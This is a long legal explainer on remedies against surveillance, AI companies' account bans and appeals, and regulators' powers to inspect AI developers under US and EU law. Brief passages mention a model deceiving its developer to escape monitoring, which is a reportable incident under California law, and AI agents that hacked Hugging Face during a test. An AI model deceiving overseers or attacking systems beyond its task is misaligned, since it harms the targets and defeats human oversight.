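Prosecutors have to produce their evidence in court, so defendants can ask a judge to exclude it. But most people whom a government or company monitors never face trial, and many never learn that anyone looked at their data. In the United States, that usually prevents a challenge, because anyone who sues over secret surveillance must first show that it affected them. Britain has a tribunal that investigates complaints without such proof, and the US government has set up a similar body for Europeans. Users whom an AI company wrongly bans or reports can appeal to the company, and those in Europe can also use data protection law.

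### Finding out

Officers who search a house under a warrant must leave a copy of it and a list of what they took. If they serve a warrant on an AI company for a user's data, the company gets the copy. The Stored Communications Act doesn't require police with a warrant to notify the user, so the user depends on the company's promise to do so.

A judge can forbid the company to keep that promise if telling the user might endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. Microsoft sued the Justice Department over these gag orders in 2016, after receiving 2,576 of them in 18 months. About two-thirds had no end date. Microsoft dropped the suit in 2017, after the department told prosecutors to limit most orders to a year. When an order expires, the company may tell the user, but the law doesn't require anyone to.

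Congress set stricter notice rules for wiretaps. The judge must normally have the people named in the order notified within 90 days after the wiretap ends. Someone whose calls police recorded for a week therefore has a stronger right to be told than someone whose chatbot conversations police copied for two years.

Published statistics don't help an individual either. Anthropic waits a year to report the national security demands it receives, and it gave its 2024 total only as a range of 0 to 99, so readers can't tell whether it received any.

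Companies can also act against users without telling them. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

### Proving it

Federal courts hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, meaning they have suffered a concrete injury or are about to. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the programme for monitoring foreigners abroad. They regularly spoke to the kind of foreigners the government was likely to target, and some had started flying abroad to meet them in person.

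The Court ruled against the plaintiffs five to four. Justice Alito wrote that their fear rested on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, win the surveillance court's approval, succeed in collecting messages, and collect the plaintiffs' messages among them. According to Willamette Law Online's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and people cannot create an injury by spending money to avoid a harm they fear.

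Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the surveillance was as likely as most events that common sense predicts. A hypothetical calculation supports his view. If a lawyer writes to 50 people abroad, and the government has a 5 per cent chance of targeting each of them, independently of the others, the chance that it collects some of her messages is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. But she can't say which contact it targeted, and the government won't tell her. Alito defended this secrecy by arguing that if filing a lawsuit forced the government to reveal whom it was watching, a terrorist could sue to find out.

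The majority also reasoned that someone would be able to challenge the law, because the government must notify defendants before using evidence from Section 702 against them. The government's lawyer had assured the justices of this. But the Justice Department had not been telling defendants when its evidence derived indirectly from the programme, and it changed its practice only later in 2013. So Agron Hasbajrami, who won the 2025 ruling on searches by name, learned of the surveillance only after his sentencing.

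Evidence of monitoring may not be enough to get a trial. In 2021, a federal appeals court found that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had enough evidence of NSA monitoring to go to trial on whether it had standing to sue. The court still dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

### Winning the principle but not the case

Okello Chatrie easily established standing because prosecutors used his location data against him. The good-faith exception may still prevent him from benefiting from his Supreme Court victory.

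The good-faith exception comes from *United States v. Leon* (1984). Judges exclude evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and the Court reasoned that officers who obey a judge's warrant have done nothing that needs deterring. To overcome the exception, a defendant has to show that the officer lied in the application or was reckless about its truth, that the judge rubber-stamped it, that it contained almost no facts, or that the warrant was so obviously defective that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

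Chatrie's trial judge found that the geofence warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but still admitted the evidence. In his dissent from the Supreme Court's ruling in June, Justice Alito put Chatrie's chances of excluding it at "virtually zero" and called the majority's opinion advisory. Justice Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit could reconsider good faith, and that courts may settle the constitutional question first to guide police in future. The Fourth Circuit has since scheduled argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

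Kagan's reply works well for house searches, which police will still be doing in twenty years, but less well for a technology that companies redesign every few years. Google had put its location data out of police reach eleven months before the Court ruled, so nearly everyone whom police found with that kind of warrant falls under the old, uncertain law. The ruling will probably mainly help people whose data police seek in some other way, such as by searching chat logs.

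The good-faith exception has limits. In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit threw out Earl Griffin's gun conviction because police had described his whole neighbourhood as a drug market without tying recent dealing to the house they searched. Judge DeAndrea Gist Benjamin wrote that the Fourth Amendment "does not permit suspicion by geography", according to The Daily Record's *4th Circuit says proximity to drug market does not justify search* (2026). That reasoning will appeal to Chatrie's lawyers, but the rule that police need recent facts about a particular house is old, so officers can fairly be expected to know it, whereas no court had ruled on geofence warrants in 2019. Judge Toby Heytens, who dissented in Griffin's case on good-faith grounds, had already ruled against Chatrie on the same grounds.

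Defendants also do better when officers go beyond what the warrant allows. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit refused to apply the exception to a naval investigator who had searched a phone without authority, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Divided court affirms suppression of child sexual abuse evidence* (2025). In the fraud case against Daniel Chu, a former car-loan executive, agents marked whole message threads as relevant because a few texts were, so they included family conversations and messages from years outside the investigation. Steptoe's *When a Responsive Text Does Not Make the Entire Thread Responsive* (2026) explains that the judge excluded some of those threads but refused to exclude everything. A long chatbot conversation that covers both taxes and marriage would raise the same problem.

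### Complaining without proof

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about surveillance by the intelligence agencies, the police and other public bodies. Complaining is free, and complainants don't need a lawyer or evidence that anyone watched them, only a plausible reason to think they might be at risk of surveillance. The agencies must give the tribunal any documents it asks for, and it can examine them in secret while a security-cleared lawyer tests the agency's case. When a legal question arises, the tribunal often assumes that the complainant's allegations are true and hears public arguments about whether such surveillance would be lawful.

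If the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal finds nothing unlawful, it tells the complainant only that it has made no determination in their favour. That could mean that nobody monitored them or that the monitoring was lawful. If the tribunal upholds the complaint, it says so and can cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy records and award compensation. In 2015 it decided about 220 cases and found for the complainant in eight.

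One of the eight was Amnesty International, whose American branch had lost in *Clapper* two years earlier. The tribunal found that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had lawfully intercepted some of Amnesty's emails but kept them longer than its own rules allowed. Amnesty received no compensation, but it learned that its emails had been intercepted, which no American court would have told it. In December 2024 the tribunal ordered the Northern Ireland police to pay £4,000 each to two journalists, Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, whom the force had unlawfully monitored to find their source.

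The US Data Protection Review Court does less for complainants. President Biden created the scheme by executive order in 2022, after the EU's highest court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to America. A European complains to their national data protection authority, which forwards the complaint to an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The official investigates and can order agencies to fix violations. The complainant can then ask for a review by three judges, whom the attorney general appoints from outside the government. A special advocate argues the complainant's side but cannot tell them what the files contain.

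Every complainant receives the same standard reply, that the review either found no violation or led to an order to correct one. So a person who wins never knows it, and outsiders can't tell how many complaints the judges have upheld. According to the European Commission's first review, in October 2024, nobody had yet complained.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 data agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, partly because of the review court. He lost in September 2025 and appealed. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out his grounds. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges leave them too dependent on the executive, and that a court resting on an executive order isn't "established by law". He also objects that American agencies can collect data in bulk without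 an independent body's prior approval, and that the president can secretly change the permitted purposes.

The EU Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal by 19 November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The court could avoid these questions by dismissing the appeal for lack of standing, as the law professor Theodore Christakis argued it should in a discussion for the Cross-Border Data Forum.

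Events in Washington have strengthened his case. Satish (2026) points out in *Third Time's the Charm?* that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which was supposed to review the complaints system every year, lost its quorum in January 2025. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court then let the president dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. In July, European data protection authorities asked the European Commission to review the agreement. Louisa Klingvall, an official there, answers that the ruling mostly concerns the agreement's commercial side. That is true of the trade commission's role, but if the president can remove officials whom Congress had protected, the attorney general's regulations seem weak protection for the review court's judges. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose cases brought down the two earlier agreements, is preparing another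 case.

*The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) quotes Latombe's complaint that Europeans have fewer rights than Americans because "at least the American can appeal". After *Clapper*, he is only partly right, because an American who merely suspects surveillance can't use the review court and can't get past the standing rule in other courts. If Latombe wins, Europeans could also be worse off for a time, because the executive order lets the attorney general withdraw the complaint route from countries that stop allowing data transfers.

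### Appealing to an AI company

Users at least know when they have been banned. OpenAI's banned users can appeal through a link in the ban email or through an online form, and OpenAI asks them for account details and any relevant context. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, and replies are slower than usual. Each company decides appeals against its own bans.

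Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). By its count, bans fell in the first half of 2025, then reached 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026), a Chinese article on the company's July figures, reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, with only 42,000 reversed on appeal.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
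|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The last row leaves the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. If the 42,000 successful appeals were the only mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned about one account in 270. If the people who didn't appeal had as good a case as those who did, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. The true number is probably nearer 42,000, because Anthropic bans accounts opened from countries it doesn't serve, and operators of fake accounts rarely bother to appeal. But the company may reject good appeals, and it doesn't publish its reasons for bans or how many concerned violence, so outsiders can't work out the error rate that matters most for referrals.

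Users complain most about the lack of reasons. The Chinese article describes a paying customer whose appeal failed in October and who was given only a general reference to the usage policy. On OpenAI's user forum, in a thread called *Account Deactivated*, one person reported that support staff called the decision final, named no violation and suggested opening a new account with another email address. That advice seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that it tries to keep banned users out. In another thread, also called *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked about refused appeals, and a reply acknowledged that a known fault had wrongly closed some accounts. The *Public Data* page of No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign site, lists no appeal results from OpenAI comparable to Anthropic's.

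### What European law adds

Where the EU's Digital Services Act applies, a company that stores users' content must send a statement of reasons when it restricts someone for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must give the facts, the rule, any use of automated tools and the ways to object. Online platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and may not leave decisions on them to software alone. If the user is still dissatisfied, the platform must cooperate with an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform pays its fees, but the decision isn't binding.

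Independent appeals bodies seem to find many mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes with Facebook, TikTok and others, reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform, partly because platforms often failed to send it the disputed content.

The Act's complaint and dispute duties apply to platforms, which it defines as services that spread users' content to the public. These duties would therefore cover a ChatGPT conversation that someone publishes through a sharing feature, but probably not the private conversations that lead to a ban for threats. The duty to give reasons covers private chats too, if a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accepts that the Act covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. Treating ChatGPT's web search as a very large search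 engine would not help banned users, because that status requires risk assessments and audits but gives users no right to complain.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask a company for a copy of their data and ask who it has disclosed the data to. Article 22 also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

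OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that employees review serious cases, but that defence depends on how real the review is. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber closed the accounts of drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result that year, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the classifier. A user would still have to show a significant effect, which is easier for a developer who has lost a business than for someone whose only loss is a diary.

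### A private court

Some companies might prefer to fund an outside body for appeals, as Meta did. Its Oversight Board, a panel of academics, lawyers, journalists and former politicians, has reviewed decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts since 2020. Meta must follow the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the board's policy recommendations, but can reject them.

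Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back to punish the board for a single ruling, though the board will eventually need more. This arrangement has made the board independent enough to overturn Meta's original decision in most of its cases.

Meta's Oversight Board received nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023 and issued 53 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. An individual therefore has almost no chance of a hearing, though the board can correct a rule that affects many people. Meta also controls which subjects the board can consider. The board took its first case on a permanently closed account only in January 2026, and Meta had ended its American fact-checking programme a year earlier without consulting the board.

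A tribunal for banned chatbot users would have to read private conversations and explain its decisions without revealing them, whereas the board publishes the posts it judges, which were mostly public already. The tribunal could do more for users by ruling on a random sample of bans and referrals and publishing the error rate than by choosing a few landmark cases.

### One user in Denver and in Lyon

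Suppose Nadia, a hospital nurse, is writing a thriller about a shooting on her ward. She asks a chatbot which doors the gunman would use and uploads a floor plan. The classifier flags her, a reviewer believes the threat is real, and the company bans her and tells the police. Two officers visit, read her manuscript and leave.

If Nadia lives in Denver, she first fills in the company's appeal form. At best she gets her account back, perhaps without an explanation. The law doesn't require the company to tell the police that it was mistaken. She can request the police report under Colorado's public records law, and it may show who reported her.

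A monitored user who hasn't been charged with a crime can't ask a judge to exclude evidence. A suit against the officers would probably fail too if they read only what the company's staff had already read. If detectives also obtained a warrant for the user's whole account, a gag order could keep the user from finding out, and officers who rely on a warrant are rarely liable.

Her remaining option is to sue the company, but its terms allow it to close accounts, federal law permits good-faith disclosures in an emergency, and American courts usually protect honest reports to the police from defamation claims. To overcome that protection, she would have to show that the reviewer didn't really believe she was dangerous, and the evidence for that is in the company's files. Few lawyers would take the case because the harm is a lost chatbot account and an unpleasant evening. In practice, she can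 only use the appeal form.

In Lyon, Nadia could also demand a statement of reasons, although the company might deny that the Act covers private chats. Her GDPR request is more promising. The company normally has a month to send her the data it holds on her, including any about the flag, and to tell her who received it. It may hold back the referral if revealing it would harm an investigation. If it refuses without good reason, she can complain to the French data protection authority, which would probably pass the case to Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their European subsidiaries. The Irish regulator can order the company to comply and can fine it, but large cases there have taken years.

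She could instead sue in a French court for compensation. She would have to prove actual harm, though the EU Court of Justice has accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count. She can also ask the French police to correct or erase their record. If they refuse to let her see it, the data protection authority can check it on her behalf, but it may tell her only that it has done the check.

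If the referral went through the FBI, as the Brazilian farmer's did, there is another copy in the United States. The Data Protection Review Court can't help with that copy, because the court deals only with signals intelligence and the company volunteered this information. Nadia could ask the FBI for the file under the US Freedom of Information Act, which is open to foreigners but lets the bureau withhold many investigative records.

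## Can a regulator inspect an AI developer without a court order?

An American regulator generally needs a warrant to search an AI developer's offices or computers if the company refuses to let it in. The regulator can demand documents without one, but the company may ask a judge to block the demand. Congress, California and New York have not given officials a right to test the most advanced models. The European Commission has that right. Its detailed rules, in force since August 2026, let it order a developer to share everything the company's own employees can see, without first getting a judge's approval.

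### Inspections in American law

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector asked to inspect a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, and the owner, Bill Barlow, turned him away because he had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with Barlow but made the warrant easy to get. The agency doesn't need evidence that a particular firm has broken the rules if it can show the judge that it chose the firm under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of people who work in each industry. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

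Judges don't always accept this lower standard. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused an administrative warrant for an immigration raid on a workplace and required the government to meet the criminal standard, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use*.

Agencies can obtain documents more easily. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop colluding and then demanded reports on how they were complying. The Supreme Court held that an agency may demand records just to check that nobody is breaking the law. The agency must have authority over the subject, its demand must be reasonably definite, and the records must be relevant. A subpoena for a developer's safety test results would usually meet that standard. A demand for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training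 that make the model work, would be harder to defend, because weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets and the agency would have to explain why the test results weren't enough.

The company must also have a chance to object. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule because owners could not put their case to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. Police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months, find nothing, and still arrest the owner for refusing the next search. The Court said a subpoena would solve the problem, since an officer can fill one in on the spot without probable cause. An officer who suspects tampering can guard the register until the owner's objection is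 heard. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be an order to preserve its records.

### Is frontier AI a "closely regulated" industry?

Inspectors don't need a warrant in trades that the Supreme Court calls closely regulated. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers walked into a Brooklyn junkyard and asked Joseph Burger for his licence and his list of vehicles. He had neither, and their search turned up stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because the state regulated junkyards heavily to stop the trade in stolen parts, so their owners could expect little privacy. LibreTexts' *Administrative Searches*, a textbook chapter, calls that description of junkyards somewhat implausible.

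Even in a closely regulated trade, a warrantless inspection must meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve that interest, and the statute must limit whom inspectors may visit, and when, well enough to take the place of a warrant.

By 2015 the Court had put only four industries in this category: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It kept hotels out because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

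Danger is the best argument for adding frontier AI to the closely regulated industries, which can be inspected without a warrant. California and New York both wrote their laws to prevent a model from contributing to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. That sounds more like mining, which counts as closely regulated, than like hotels, which don't. The AI industry's youth doesn't rule it out. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court reasoned that if only the length of regulation counted, even nuclear power could never have qualified. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares possible AI licences with the approvals that aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors need. A developer that needed such a licence would have little reason to be surprised by an inspection.

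But nobody has created the licence. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, and none creates an inspection programme. Warrantless visits would therefore fail the third *Burger* condition, because no statute would limit the inspectors' choices. They would probably fail the second too, since a judge can issue a warrant in secret.

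Lower courts have applied the "closely regulated" label more generously than the Supreme Court. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit extended it to massage businesses in California, where most frontier developers are based and where the court's rulings bind federal judges. Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026) adds pharmacies, day-care centres and jewellers to the list. In Maine, federally licensed lobster boats must carry GPS trackers that report their position every minute. A federal appeals court upheld the requirement (Saks, 2025, *Federal appeals court upholds state's right to track location of lobstermen*). The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 5 October 2026, so officials can track about 1,200 lobster fishermen in the state, according to AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*.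 The refusal leaves the broad reading in place without endorsing it.

In 2024, the Tenth Circuit would not assume that a Kansas kennel was closely regulated, although state law required its owner to admit inspectors within 30 minutes of their arrival. It sent the case back for further review. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the factors the court identified include any history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the regulation is, whether other states have similar rules, and the danger to the public. Only the danger factor would strongly favour treating frontier AI as closely regulated. A judge would probably decline to do so today, but a federal licence with scheduled inspections could change that within a few years.

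A law that reduced an AI developer's privacy would also affect its users. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) describes how governments used regulatory powers over companies such as Uber and Airbnb to collect data about individuals. An inspector with free access to an AI developer's systems could read users' conversations, so the law would need a separate rule to protect users' privacy.

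### How the EU procedure works

The AI Act puts the European Commission, through its AI Office, in charge of supervising general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A panel of independent scientists might, for example, warn the office that a new model could help attackers break into the control systems of power stations.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the developer's documents on training and testing. The AI Office may also invite the company to a "structured dialogue" about its safeguards. If the documents leave doubts about compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

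Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer may have to provide access to the source code, the weights and the machines that run the model, including "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The developer may not impose technical limits that materially hinder the evaluation. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

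The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or its rivals in at least the previous twelve months. If the developer objects that an expert doesn't meet the legal criteria, it must prove this "manifestly and unequivocally" to get the expert dismissed.

If the tests confirm the danger, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access as well as for breaking the substantive rules.

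In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must see a risk of serious damage to health or safety and an apparent breach of the Act. The Act sets no time limit on these orders, whereas the Digital Services Act allows comparable orders only for a specified period. A developer could lose its lead over competitors in a few months' delay, even if the Commission later found nothing wrong.

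Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers. The EU courts can annul decisions and cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

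American law would require earlier review, because under *Patel* a company must be able to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it risks a penalty. In the EU, the Commission both seeks the access and decides whether to fine the company for refusing. A developer can sue to annul the access decision before it is fined, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it, which normally requires proof of urgency.

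According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), national authorities that police AI products in the EU can enter business premises and inspect them unannounced. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, which cover AI models, provide for document requests, technical access and corrective measures, but not office inspections.

### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that can see the evaluation questions can train the model to answer them well without removing the underlying danger. The questions might also contain dangerous material, such as details of a weakness in a power station's software.

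But a developer's logs also record what the inspector did. Without them, the company couldn't show that an expert had copied the weights, opened users' conversations or tested things unrelated to the stated purpose. A hacker who got in during the evaluation might also leave no trace. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep its own log. Searches made with the FBI's filtering tool were hard to judge afterwards because they weren't logged.

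The company can detect copying of its model without seeing the Commission's questions. Suppose the Commission tests a model on the developer's computers with 100,000 questions and gets answers of about 1,000 words each. The answers would take up roughly 0.6 gigabytes, while the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes. A meter that recorded only the volume of data leaving the building would therefore easily distinguish a test from a theft. It wouldn't show whether the inspector had read users' chats, since these take up little space. To check that, the Commission could log its own activity and have an independent body, such as the EU's data protection supervisor, hold the record until the evaluation ended. The regulation allows both arrangements, because it permits the Commission to switch off logs only as far as necessary.

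### What California and New York can demand

California's law has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) share much of their text. Both require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The summaries matter because a company may use a model for months before releasing it. Officials must keep them confidential, and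 developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Can officials test the model? | No | No | Yes |
| Can officials demand the weights? | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

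Both states cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's.

New York also makes large developers register, name their main owners and share the cost of the office that supervises them. That office can add reporting requirements by regulation. National Law Review reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California protects employees who report dangers, while New York dropped similar protections and an outside audit requirement from the final version of its law.

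Neither law lets officials enter an office, run a test or demand the results behind a developer's summary. If a developer left an alarming result out of its summary, the state would probably learn of it only from an employee. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois will rely on independent auditors to check this.

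California's law also defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the attack began during a test of hacking ability and nobody is known to have been hurt, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it. Attorney General Bonta used a subpoena to investigate instead, and states may learn more from general powers like that than from the new reports.

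Congress could replace much of this. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require incident reports and outside reviews of developers, and would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Stricter state laws would survive, according to a sponsor's 19 November summary of the bill, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Another bill, introduced on 10 November, would come closer to the European system by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, for a 30-day review that the agency could extend by another 30 days.

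### Watching through the cloud provider

A regulator can also learn about a developer from the company that rents it computers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal drew partly on an order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department doesn't appear to have made the rule final, so American cloud providers seem to have no general duty to report large training runs. The department probably still has authority to require the identity checks, which Trump ordered in January 2021, and export controls can still restrict what providers sell to some foreign customers. In the European Union, developers must notify the Commission themselves when a model passes a computing threshold.

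*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes going further by having American companies notify the government of large data centres, frontier training runs and large computing jobs for foreign customers. Auditors of the biggest data centres could later receive detailed but anonymised usage reports.

A cloud provider could identify customers who rent enough chips for a large training run without reading anything they store. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, which is about what a customer gets by renting 32,000 chips for 90 days. The provider can see that from the bill. But it can't easily tell whether the customer is training one large model or several small ones, and a developer who split the work among three providers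 might stay under each one's threshold.

The Fourth Amendment would probably allow a law requiring cloud providers to report their customers' computing use. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report large transfers abroad. A bill for computing time looks more like a bank record than like the location history in *Chatrie*, because it reveals little about anyone's private life. The providers' conflict of interest is more troubling. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers and also build models that compete with theirs. If providers had to report customers who looked suspicious, they could use the reports to harass rivals, so a fixed numerical threshold would be safer. The provider could also send the customer a copy of each report.

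### When the regulator has its own interests

The most obvious risk of an inspection is that trade secrets will leak. A rival would pay a great deal for a frontier model's weights, and an expert who has seen them may later want a job there. The EU regulation binds experts to secrecy and requires the Commission to check their security before appointing them, but it doesn't bar them from joining a competitor later. It is stricter with the outside lawyers who read the file for a developer. For three years after the investigation, they must report any job they take with the developer or a competitor. Applying the same rule to experts would be an improvement, and if experts tested the model on the developer's own machines, they would seldom need a copy of it.

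xAI went to court to protect its secrets, arguing that a California law requiring it to publish a summary of its training data took its property without compensation, as Lawfare explains. A federal judge declined to block the law in March 2026. An inspection should be easier to defend than a publication requirement, as long as the regulator keeps what it learns confidential.

Political pressure can make a regulator too harsh or too lenient. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. The Cato Institute (2026) criticised the decision as opaque and said nobody had expected it. Anthropic was already fighting the government in court over the company's refusal to accept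 the military's terms. The department may have acted only for security reasons, but its secrecy made that hard for outsiders to check. When a regulator must give written reasons, as Article 92 requires, a court can test those reasons.

The new Congress could bring pressure from Democrats, who won both chambers in November and who, Senator Ed Markey wrote, would have to "plant new forests" for their subpoenas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Judges rarely block congressional subpoenas in advance, so companies have less protection against a committee than against a regulator.

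Courts help less when a regulator is too lenient, because nobody can easily force it to inspect. The European Commission might be too lenient, for example, if the American government pressed it to leave American companies alone. The EU system has two partial remedies. The scientific panel can issue a formal alert, which the Commission would find awkward to ignore. Companies that build on a model can also complain about its developer, and if the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let them comment before it closes the case.

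One remedy for selective enforcement, from *Barlow's*, is to choose whom to inspect under a neutral plan. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* describes a recent ruling against a scheme that let officers search cannabis shops as they pleased. The EU regulation has no selection plan, and the Commission decides case by case whom to inspect. The Commission could combine inspections prompted by evidence with others chosen at random. If it drew one of eight developers at random each quarter, the chance of drawing the same one four times in a row would be 1 in 512, so a company drawn that often would have good grounds to question the draw in court.

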